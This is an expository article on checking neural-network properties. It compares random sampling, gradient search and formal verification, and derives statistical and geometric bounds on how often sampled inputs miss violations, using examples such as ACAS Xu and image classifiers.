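# Random sampling of input regions and the probabilistic guarantees it supports

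## Input regions, properties and three ways to check them

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns another list, often one score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. In many uses, the network must also behave correctly on inputs that no example covers, such as every slightly altered copy of a photograph or every combination of sensor readings within given limits. There are far too many of these inputs to test them all.

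Random sampling is the way round the difficulty that takes the least computation. One draws points from the set at random, runs the network on each and counts the failures. The count supports a probabilistic guarantee, a statement about how often the network fails. A worst-case guarantee, that the set contains no failures at all, is much stronger, because a network can be right almost everywhere near an input and still wrong somewhere. Christian Szegedy and colleagues made such failures famous with image classifiers whose answers changed after alterations too small to see. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network cannot learn a worst-case requirement from data alone, since the requirement covers inputs outside the data set.

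### Regions, distances and properties

The set of inputs over which a requirement must hold is the input region. For images it is usually a ball, which contains every point within some distance ε of a given picture. Two distances are common. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change in any single coordinate:

‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

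‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 2ε. The same radius can allow much larger changes under the ℓ∞ distance than under the ℓ2 distance. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 coordinates, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel shift by 0.1 at once, and a corner of that cube lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the centre.

A ball has a single radius, which suits pixels because they all share one scale. Sensor readings mix feet, radians and feet per second, so a single radius makes little sense for them and a hyper-rectangle fits better. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) defines a hyper-rectangle by a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ on each coordinate, so that it contains every x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. The ℓ∞ ball is the special case in which all sides have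 equal length. A hyper-rectangle need not surround a data point and can cover a whole class of situations that engineers care about.

A property is a statement of the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where the precondition P defines the input region and the postcondition Q is the requirement on the output f(x). For an image classifier, P might be "x lies within ε of this picture of a dog" and Q might be "the class with the highest score is dog". A violation, or counterexample, is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. When the region is a small neighbourhood of a correctly classified input, a violation is usually called an adversarial example.

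### An aircraft collision-avoidance property

The oldest standard test case for such properties is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties for these networks. Tool developers still use them, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists them among that year's benchmarks.

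Each network takes five readings about the aircraft ("ownship") and a nearby intruder, and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best action. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. Its precondition gives each of three readings only a lower or an upper bound. The remaining limits come from the system's ordinary sensor ranges, which Katz and colleagues state under another property.

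| Input | Full sensor range | Region for property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | full range |
| Heading of intruder relative to ownship (radians) | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | full range |
| Speed of ownship (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Speed of intruder (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |

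The postcondition is that the score for clear of conflict is never the highest of the five. Lower scores are better, so the network must never rate continuing on the present course as the worst action when the intruder is about 17 kilometres away and barely moving. This requirement is modest because the network may still advise a turn. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks used when the previous advisory was not clear of conflict.

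### How often a property fails, and whether it fails at all

To measure failure one needs a number as well as a yes or no. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, encode a property in a function s(x) that is at least 0 exactly when x violates the property. For property 2, write c for the clear-of-conflict score and a₁ to a₄ for the other four. A suitable violation score is

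s(x) = c − max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

A score of −200 means that some other advisory is rated 200 points worse than clear of conflict, so the property holds at that point. At 0 or above, clear of conflict is the worst action or tied for worst, so the property fails. For an image classifier, the score is the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the right class, so the property is violated if even one wrong class has an output equal to or higher than that of the right class.

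Two different quantities follow from s. The violation rate is the probability that a random point of the region is a violation:

violation rate = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and p is the input distribution, from which X is drawn. When the property is that a classifier keeps giving the correct class, one minus the violation rate is the probabilistic robustness. The other quantity is the maximum of s over the region. If this maximum is below 0, the property holds everywhere in the region and the worst-case guarantee is true.

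If the maximum of s is below 0, the violation rate is 0. But a low violation rate doesn't prove that the property holds. Suppose property 2 failed only inside a box that spans a tenth of the region's width along each of its five coordinates. Under a uniform input distribution, the violation rate would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the property would still be false. Even a rate of exactly 0 doesn't quite prove the property, because s might touch 0 at an isolated point, which has no volume.

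The violation rate also depends on p, while the maximum depends only on the region. Webb and colleagues use a uniform distribution over a ball as one example, and note that p can also reflect that some violations do more damage than others. For an aircraft, one might prefer a distribution that resembles real encounters, which would give the same network a different violation rate. It also matters that p is defined over the region itself, because the box for property 2 fills only about 0.02% of the full sensor space, and uniform draws from the full ranges would land in it about once in 5,000 tries.

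### Random sampling, gradient search and formal verification

A violation found by any of the methods proves the property false, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. The methods differ in what you can conclude when they find none.

Random sampling draws N independent points from p and computes s at each. The fraction with s(x) ≥ 0 estimates the violation rate. If no sampled point is a violation, the violation rate lies below some bound at a chosen confidence level, and this bound shrinks as N grows. The method needs no access to the network's internals and works for any architecture. Webb and colleagues stress that violations in such problems are typically very rare, so plain sampling needs an impractical number of points to estimate their probability well. Even a large sample doesn't prove that there are no violations. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification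 work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and judge this insufficient to show that a network has no faulty behaviour between the points tested.

Gradient search goes looking for trouble. It uses the fact that one can compute the gradient of s, the direction in which a small change of the input raises the score fastest. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows when the aim is to push s up:

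1. Start at a point in the region, either the original data point or a random one.
2. Compute the gradient of s with respect to the input, leaving the network's weights fixed.
3. Take a small step uphill. In an ℓ∞ ball the usual step moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In an ℓ2 ball the step follows the gradient itself.
4. If the new point lies outside the region, project it back to the nearest point inside. For a hyper-rectangle this means resetting any coordinate that has passed a bound to that bound; for an ℓ2 ball it means shortening the displacement from the centre to length ε.
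5. Stop if s has reached 0. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a fixed number of steps begin again from a new starting point.

Implementations often apply the same steps to the training loss instead of s. PGD can find violations that random points would almost never hit, because each step uses information about where the score rises. But s has many local peaks, so a search can climb one that stays below 0 and miss a violation elsewhere. A PGD run that finds no violation therefore doesn't prove that none exists. It also gives no bound on the violation rate, because the points it visits are not independent draws from p. SoundnessBench, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find, to catch verification tools that wrongly declare a property proved.

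Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no violation exists. Most of the networks in question use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0. If we fix which units pass their input through and which return 0, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether a violation exists in that case. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. Their algorithm, Reluplex, splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

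Many newer tools pass the whole input region through the network layer by layer and compute an interval that is certain to contain every possible output. If the resulting upper bound on s is below 0, the property holds. If not, the bound may be too loose, so the tool splits the region (or the cases for some unit) in two and tries each part again. The best score found by sampling or PGD is a lower bound on the maximum of s, and formal verification provides an upper bound. Tools often combine these methods. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD first and attempts a proof only if PGD finds no counterexample.

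A verifier can return "proved", "violated" or no answer within the time allowed, which leaves the property open. A proof covers every point of the region, whatever the input distribution, but it usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues list the mismatch between this idealised network and the rounded arithmetic of real computers among the field's unsolved problems. Ladner and colleagues note that a point very close to s = 0 can count as a violation or not depending on numerical details. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding.

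A result also counts as proved only if the method used is sound. Another 2026 entrant, SobolBox, evaluates the network at evenly spread points, refines the most promising ones by optimization, and reports that a property holds when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. The tool computes this range only from points it has visited, so the true range may be wider.

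### From checking to training

The distinction between the violation rate and the maximum also arises when one trains a network to satisfy a property. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise a loss L, which grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. For a training input x with correct answer y, one can minimise either the average loss over the region around x or the loss at the region's worst point.

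| Aim | Quantity that training minimises over θ | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Low average loss | mean over (x, y) of [ mean over x′ drawn from p of L(x′, y; θ) ] | Noise augmentation: add random noise to each training input |
| Low maximum loss | mean over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in the region of L(x′, y; θ) ] | Adversarial training: run PGD in each region and train on the worst point it finds |

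Both objectives average over the training data and differ only in the inner operation. Both also replace the quantity of interest with a smooth loss. The violation rate counts failures, and a count provides no gradient to follow, so training uses a loss that penalizes near misses as well as failures. In adversarial training, PGD may also fail to find the true maximum.

For a classifier the loss is ready to hand. For a postcondition such as that of property 2, somebody has to construct one, and differentiable logics do this mechanically by translating a logical formula into a loss. The translation in DL2, a system that Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced, has three main rules. The comparison t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0), "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. The result is 0 exactly when the formula is true. Property 2 requires that a₁ or a₂ or a₃ or a₄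 be greater than c, so its loss, leaving aside a small extra term for ties, is

max(c − a₁, 0) × max(c − a₂, 0) × max(c − a₃, 0) × max(c − a₄, 0)

If c exceeds the other scores by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the loss is the product of these margins, 24. As soon as one of the other scores overtakes c, the loss drops to 0.

When the precondition describes a simple shape such as a ball, Fischer and colleagues leave it out of the loss and enforce it with the projection step of PGD. If the loss had one term for staying in the region and another for breaking the requirement, the terms would differ greatly in size, and gradient methods would tend to optimise one and neglect the other. Flinkow and colleagues extend the approach to arbitrary hyper-rectangles and minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary data loss and the worst logical loss in the region.

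Other differentiable logics use different rules, which affect training. Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic in which truth ranges from 0 to 1, translates "and" as the smaller of two values, so raising the larger value doesn't change the result. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compare these systems in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. They cite an earlier proof that no translation of "and" can increase whenever either part becomes truer and also satisfy two ordinary logical laws: that "A and A" equals A, and that grouping does not matter.

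These rules for Q don't determine how to interpret "for every x". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) attaches a probability distribution to x but interprets "for every" through the point where the formula is least true, which corresponds to the maximum-loss objective. Training on random points with the same logical loss would instead minimize the average loss.

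## Statistical theory: what a finite random sample proves

A short calculation turns a count of failures into a guarantee. It assumes that the N sampled points are independent draws from the input distribution, and that nobody changes the network after seeing them. Write v for the violation rate. Each draw satisfies the property with probability 1 − v, so

P(no violation among N draws) = (1 − v)^N

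### The zero-failure bound

If v is large, a clean sample is unlikely. Choose a small number α, such as 0.05, and find the rate v₀ at which a clean sample has probability exactly α:

(1 − v₀)^N = α, so v₀ = 1 − α^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/α) / N

A network with a true violation rate above v₀ produces a clean sample with probability less than α. Anyone who concludes that v ≤ v₀ whenever a sample is clean is therefore wrong with probability at most α, whatever the network. N clean draws thus show that v ≤ v₀ at confidence level 1 − α. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/N.

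| Clean draws | Bound on v at 95% confidence | Bound on v at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 6.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0069% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% (one in a million) | 0.00023% |

The bound never reaches 0. The imagined failure of property 2 lies in a box that fills one part in 100,000 of the region. A sample of 1,000 uniform draws has a 99% chance of missing that box, and a tester needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters from the earlier work on collision avoidance had been independent and free of failures, they would have supported a bound of about two in a million for encounters of the kind simulated.

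### Samples that contain violations

Suppose k of the N draws are violations. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the largest v at which a count of k or fewer still has probability α. It solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) vⁱ (1 − v)^(N−i) = α

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. For k = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the zero-failure bound. With 3 violations in 1,000 draws, the estimated rate is 0.3% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.77%. With 10 violations, the estimate is 1% and the limit 1.69%. A lower limit follows in the same way from the probability of k or more violations.

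These limits are conservative. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a sample of N draws has only N + 1 possible counts, and so only N + 1 possible intervals, which cannot have exactly the promised coverage at every value of v. No other deterministic interval is shorter, but randomising the endpoint gives exact coverage.

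Estimating v takes many more draws than bounding it. The observed fraction has a standard deviation of √(v(1 − v)/N), so for small v its relative standard deviation is about 1/√(Nv). Reducing this to 10% takes about 100/v draws, enough to see around 100 violations. For a violation rate of one in a million, that means 100 million draws, whereas the bound requires 3 million draws with no violations. Landing within 10% of v in 95% of samples takes more, about 384/v draws. Specialised rare-event estimators can reduce these counts.

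An absolute margin of error requires far fewer samples but is nearly useless for rare violations. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies what share of a network's internal states leads to undesired behaviour. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. About 20,700 queries give a margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. If the true share were one in a million, an estimate of 4% would still lie within that margin.

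### What the two probabilities refer to

"At most 0.3%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 0.3% limits the chance that one more draw from the same distribution is a violation. The 95% describes how often the sampling procedure yields a correct bound, since a sample may contain unusually few violations by chance. It is not the probability that the property is true, because the property is either true or false. Control theorists, who use similar bounds to design controllers, call this use of two probabilities a "double-level-of-probability approach", a phrase that *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) adopts.

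Lowering the bound v₀ on the violation rate usually takes many more extra draws than lowering α, the probability of being misled by an unlucky sample. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many draws, while cutting α tenfold adds only 2.3/v₀ draws because α enters through its logarithm. At a bound of one in a million, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% increases the number of clean draws needed from 3 million to 13.8 million.

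None of these formulas includes the number of input coordinates or the network's size or architecture. The only information they use about each draw is whether it is a violation, as if it were a flip of a coin with unknown bias. The calculation is therefore the same whether a draw is a list of five sensor readings or an image with 150,000 pixel values.

The bound on the violation rate depends on the input distribution. Suppose 1,000 uniform draws from the region for property 2 contain no violations, but real encounters fall within a part that makes up 1% of the region's volume. The 0.3% violation rate that the sample still permits could lie entirely in that part, where the rate could then be 30%. An attacker who chooses the input is an extreme case, because all the probability may be on a single violating input. If the probability of every event differs by at most Λ between two distributions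 (their total variation distance), a bound v₀ under one becomes v₀ + Λ under the other. When v₀ is one in a million, even a small Λ can make the new bound much larger.

### Stopping rules, reused points and many regions

The derivation fixes N in advance. A tester might instead draw batches of 1,000 points until one is clean, meaning it contains no violations. If v is 0.3%, each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean batch in 20 is 64%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a form of p-hacking. Peeking is harmless, however, if the tester gives up at the first violation. The tester can then stop a clean run at any time and quote the zero-failure bound, because that bound is false only after a clean run so long that its probability was at most α.

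The general remedy is a confidence sequence, a rule that produces an interval C_N after every draw and satisfies

P( v lies in C_N for every N ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − α

Ordinary intervals guarantee only that, for each N separately, v lies in C_N with probability at least 1 − α. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the key difference as whether "for every N" is inside the probability, as in a confidence sequence, or outside it. A confidence sequence stays valid under any stopping rule, even if the tester carries on after a disappointing result. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences that stay less than twice as wide as ordinary approximate intervals while the sample size varies by five orders of magnitude.

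Voráček describes a simple construction that computes a new Clopper-Pearson interval only when N reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and keeps the last interval between updates. At N = 2ᵏ, it uses α/(k(k + 1)) in place of α. These shares add up to α, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong stays below α. After 1,024 draws with no failures, a one-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.75%, compared with 0.29% for a sample size fixed beforehand. The construction saves draws in easy cases, where sampling can stop early. In one smoothing task, a related method needed 531 draws on average, while an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976.

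Testing on points used in training is a worse mistake, and adjusting α can't fix it, because training lowers the loss at exactly those points. In the extreme case, a network memorises all N points, and the sample is clean with probability 1 however large v is. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses the standard remedy, a holdout test, in which the tester finishes the design, draws new points and then applies the binomial limit. A tester who retrains the network after a failed test also needs fresh draws for the next test.

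Testing many regions creates more chances for error. If a tester bounds the violation rate around each of 10,000 images at 95% confidence, as many as 500 of the bounds may be false on average. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number m of regions, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The number of draws needed per region then depends on ln(m/α) = ln m + ln(1/α), so it rises only about fourfold in this example. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies which of 3,840 components of an image network belong to the part responsible for a behaviour. Correcting for all 3,840 decisions only roughly doubled the minimum sample, which stayed between 53 and 154 draws over the thresholds considered.

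### The largest sampled loss

Each draw also yields a number, the loss or the violation score s. The largest sampled value M may be below the maximum over the region, but it is probably at or above a high quantile. Let q be the value that the loss exceeds with probability η. M falls below q only if all N draws do, which has probability at most (1 − η)^N. As in the zero-failure calculation, it follows with confidence 1 − α that the share of the region (measured by the input distribution) with a loss above M is at most 1 − α^(1/N). For example, the largest of 1,000 losses is, with 95% confidence, at or above the 99.7% quantile of the loss.

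M is still only a lower bound on the true maximum, which could lie in a box as small as the one imagined for property 2. Ruling out a higher value requires further knowledge about the network, such as a limit on how fast s can change between neighbouring points.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) verifies a network by replacing each unit's guaranteed interval with the smallest and largest values seen in a sample. The intervals become tighter, but each covers only a stated fraction of the input region at a stated confidence level, so a result of "no violation" is no longer a proof.

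Quantile bounds of this kind are the simplest case of the scenario approach in control theory. An engineer who wants the best design θ that satisfies a constraint under nearly all random conditions draws N conditions and finds the best θ that satisfies the constraint under those N. If N is large enough, then with confidence 1 − α, the solution violates the constraint under a new random condition with probability at most η. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the assumptions, chiefly that the constraint is convex in θ and that the sampled problem always has a solution.

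A neural network is far from convex in its inputs, but this does not matter if θ is something simpler. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, make θ a single number r. For a classifier, let g(x) be the output for the correct class minus the output for one chosen wrong class. They look for the largest r such that g(Xⱼ) ≥ r at every sampled point, and the answer is just the smallest sampled margin. If it is at least 0 and

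N ≥ (2/η) (ln(1/α) + 1)

then P(g(X) < 0) ≤ η with confidence 1 − α. A smallest margin of at least 0 means only that the sample was clean, so the zero-failure bound applies directly and is cheaper. For η = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the scenario formula requires 25,026 draws and the zero-failure bound about 11,500. In their companion paper, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, use the scenario approach for a harder task, fitting a set that contains nearly all of a network's outputs. There the optimisation has several unknowns and does real work.

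The first paper also shows how much the two kinds of guarantee can differ. Anderson and Sojoudi searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius around a handwritten digit that passed their test, and averaged the result over 10 images. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, a formal method ruled out every violation up to a radius of 0.0096. Sampling with η = 0.001 gave 0.569, about 59 times as large. Part of the gap may come from a loose formal bound. The sampled radius also covers confusion with only one randomly chosen wrong class, rather than all nine. The search repeats the test at each new radius, so the failure probabilities add up, but at α = 0.00001 per test a few dozen repetitions make little difference.

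### From one region to the data distribution

All these bounds concern one region at a time. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, ask how large a region around a typical input is free of violations. They draw inputs from the data distribution and pass each one to a local robustness oracle, a procedure that returns the distance from the input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They also record the softmax score, which measures the classifier's confidence in its prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. Each input, whatever its dimension, is then represented by a point (distance, score) in the plane.

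For a radius ρ and a score κ, a counterexample is an input with a distance below ρ and a score of at least κ. In the plane of distance and score, the counterexamples lie in a quadrant. If ρ and κ were fixed before seeing the data, the zero-failure bound would suffice. Blohm and colleagues want to choose them afterward, which amounts to testing infinitely many quadrants. A Bonferroni correction cannot handle this because it divides α by the number of tests.

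They use an epsilon-net instead, a set of points that hits every quadrant whose probability is at least some threshold η. If the sample is such a net and a quadrant contains no sampled point, its probability must be below η. The proof that a random sample is probably a net goes as follows:

1. Suppose the sample, of size s, misses some quadrant of probability at least η. Imagine a second sample of the same size. It probably has at least ηs/2 points in that quadrant.
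2. Pool the 2s points and split them at random into two halves. The chance that all of those ηs/2 or more points land in the second half is at most 2^(−ηs/2).
3. Quadrants can pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of 2s points. The infinitely many quadrants thus reduce to finitely many cases, and the total chance of failure is at most about (2s)² × 2^(−ηs/2).

The exponent 2 in (2s)² is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the quadrants, a measure of how flexibly a family of sets can separate points. It depends on the plane, not the images, so the required sample size doesn't grow with the input dimension, the number of classes or the size of the network.

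The final statement is that, among inputs with a score of at least κ, the fraction with a distance below ρ is less than η/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on the fraction of all inputs that have such scores. The same sample must support this lower bound, and the method gives no conditional bound above the highest κ for which it does.

| Oracle | η | p_min | Conditional bound η/p_min | Inputs sampled (99% confidence) |
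|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 989,534 |
| auto_LiRPA (formal bounds) | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% | 31,635 |

The PGD setting would need about 53,000 inputs for one quadrant fixed in advance, and nearly 19 times as many if ρ and κ can be chosen afterwards.

The meaning of the result depends on the oracle. The formal tool returns a radius within which it has proved that the class stays the same, but the true radius may be larger. PGD returns the distance to the first violation it finds, and a closer one may exist. With PGD, the guarantee therefore concerns the violations that PGD would find around new inputs.

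Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks had between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters, and half had undergone TRADES, a form of adversarial training. On 10,000 test images, 211 runs were consistent with the guarantee and 19 were not, which is more failures than a 1% failure probability would suggest. They attribute most of the failures to a mismatch between distributions and, after excluding runs for this reason, count 5 failures in the remaining 180. Because they chose which runs to exclude after seeing the results, the lower failure count is weaker evidence for the guarantee.

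A mismatch is likely, though, because nobody can draw a million fresh images from the true distribution. The experimenters instead made new images by adding Gaussian noise to 10,000 or 12,000 held-out images per network, and the theorem covers this noisy distribution. For a shift of size Λ, Blohm and colleagues prove a weaker bound of (η + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), which in the PGD setting exceeds 1 when Λ is only half a percentage point. The good results on clean test images therefore don't follow from the theorem, but they are experimental evidence that the bounds carry over.

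"Global" robustness here means robustness across the data distribution, for inputs with a high enough softmax score, with a permitted fraction of exceptions. Robustness at every input would be useless, because a classifier whose prediction never changes near any point must predict the same class everywhere.

### Do earlier sampling methods overstate their guarantees?

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that earlier measurements of probabilistic robustness can overstate what their samples support. They criticize, for example, a method by Robey and colleagues that draws 100 points around an image and treats the observed fraction of errors as the true violation rate. The criticism is sound. If the tolerated rate is 1% and the true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 contains at most one violation about 40% of the time, and the image wrongly passes. Anderson and Sojoudi had already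 criticized the estimates of Webb and colleagues on similar grounds, since those estimates lack a formal bound.

Mu and Lim also criticize the Agresti-Coull interval, an approximation to the binomial limits that Zhang and colleagues use in a tool called PRoA. Their example has 2 violations in 30 draws and a tolerated rate of 1%. They say the exact test cannot show that the rate is below 1%, whereas the approximate interval does because its lower limit is 1.53%. But a lower limit above 1% is evidence that the rate is too high. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires an upper limit below 1%. Here the upper limit is 19.0% for the approximate interval and 19.5% for the exact one, so neither method supports a certificate. For 1,000 clean draws, the approximate upper limit is higher than the exact one, at 0.33% against 0.30%. An approximate interval can still fall short of its stated confidence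 level, and the exact one requires nothing extra, but the example does not show a serious overstatement.

Mu and Lim also object to scoring a network by the fraction of images whose violation rate is below a tolerance. If every image had a violation rate of 5% and the tolerance were 10%, the score would be 100%, even though one random perturbation in 20 would cause an error. They propose "tower robustness", the probability of a correct answer at a random point near a random input. In this example it would be 95%. Because it averages over both inputs and perturbations, it is even further from a worst-case guarantee. Their lower bound for it combines exact binomial tests around each of 10,000 test images, and reaches 90.6% for the best of six CIFAR-10 networks. The formula corrects for errors in the individual tests but treats the test images as if they were the whole data distribution. With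 10,000 images and a pass rate near 90%, the sampling error it ignores is about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

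## Geometric theory: why random points miss small violating regions in high dimensions

The zero-failure bound is the same for five sensor readings as for an image, but the failures that a clean sample can miss depend on the number of input coordinates. When there are many, violations can lie close to the centre of the region yet fill so little of it that a random sample is very unlikely to hit them.

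### A linear classifier with equal weights

Suppose a classifier adds up its d inputs and changes its answer when the sum rises by a fixed amount. The input region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around a correctly classified input, so each coordinate can shift by any δᵢ between −ε and ε. The worst perturbation shifts every coordinate by +ε and raises the sum by dε. Place the decision boundary at half this amount, so that the violations are the points with

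δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_d ≥ dε/2

An attacker reaches the violating region by shifting every coordinate by ε/2. PGD finds this shift immediately because the gradient has the same sign in every coordinate.

For a uniform random point, the result depends on d. Rescale each shift to run from 0 to 1. With d = 5, a violation then needs a sum of at least 3.75 out of 5, which by symmetry is as likely as a sum of at most 1.25. The Irwin-Hall distribution, which describes sums of independent uniform variables, gives

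P(violation) = (1.25⁵ − 5 × 0.25⁵) / 5! ≈ 2.5%

A sample of 100 points has a 92% chance of containing a violation. For large d, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit:

P(violation) ≤ exp( −2(dε/2)² / (d(2ε)²) ) = exp(−d/8)

| Coordinates d | Largest possible rise in the sum | Rise needed for a violation | Standard deviation of a random rise | Probability that a random point is a violation |
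|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5ε | 2.5ε | 1.3ε | 2.5% |
| 784 (28 by 28 grey image) | 784ε | 392ε | 16ε | below 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 colour image) | 150,528ε | 75,264ε | 224ε | below 10⁻⁸¹⁷¹ |

Random shifts mostly cancel, since about half are positive and half negative. Each has variance ε²/3, so their sum has standard deviation ε√(d/3), which grows like √d, while the sum for a perturbation chosen to avoid cancellation grows like d. With 784 coordinates, the boundary is 24 standard deviations away, and a tester would need at least 10⁴³ draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

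A large number of coordinates does not by itself make violations rare. If the classifier used only the first coordinate, with the boundary again at half the largest shift, a quarter of random points would be violations for any d.

### Random noise compared with the nearest violation

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to curved boundaries.

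If a flat boundary lies at ℓ2 distance D from the input, a line through the input in a random direction meets the boundary at a distance of D/|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the line and the shortest path to the boundary. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and |cos θ| is typically around 1/√d. The distance along the line is therefore typically about √d × D, or 388D for a 224 by 224 colour image.

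Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also consider an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The required length then falls to about √(d/m) × D. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest one, and this longer perturbation may still be too faint to see.

The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. Their condition is

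κD ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

where ζ is at least 1 and depends on m and the chosen confidence level. This is demanding for a single random direction (m = 1). Even with ζ = 1, a 784-pixel image requires R to be at least 3,920 times D. The factor d appears because a walk of length √d × D along a boundary of radius R drifts from the flat approximation by about dD²/(2R), and this drift has to stay small compared with D.

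κ is hard to measure for a large network, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction directly. On four combinations of network and image data set, with 1,000 images each, the measured distance was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times √(d/m) × D. The subspaces had between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. The agreement suggests that the boundaries near ordinary images are fairly flat. Two-dimensional slices through them also looked flat, except where the boundaries of different classes meet.

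Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, cover other shapes of noise, including the ℓ∞ ball. For a linear classifier with weights w, they compare two radii: the smallest at which the ball touches the boundary, and the smallest at which a small fixed share of its points lie beyond the boundary. Up to constants that depend on this share, the second radius is larger by a factor of

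‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ = Σᵢ |wᵢ| / √( Σᵢ wᵢ² )

The factor is √d for equal weights, about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction, and 1 for a classifier that uses a single coordinate. In the 784-coordinate example, the ball would have to be about 11 times as wide for 1.5% of its points to be violations.

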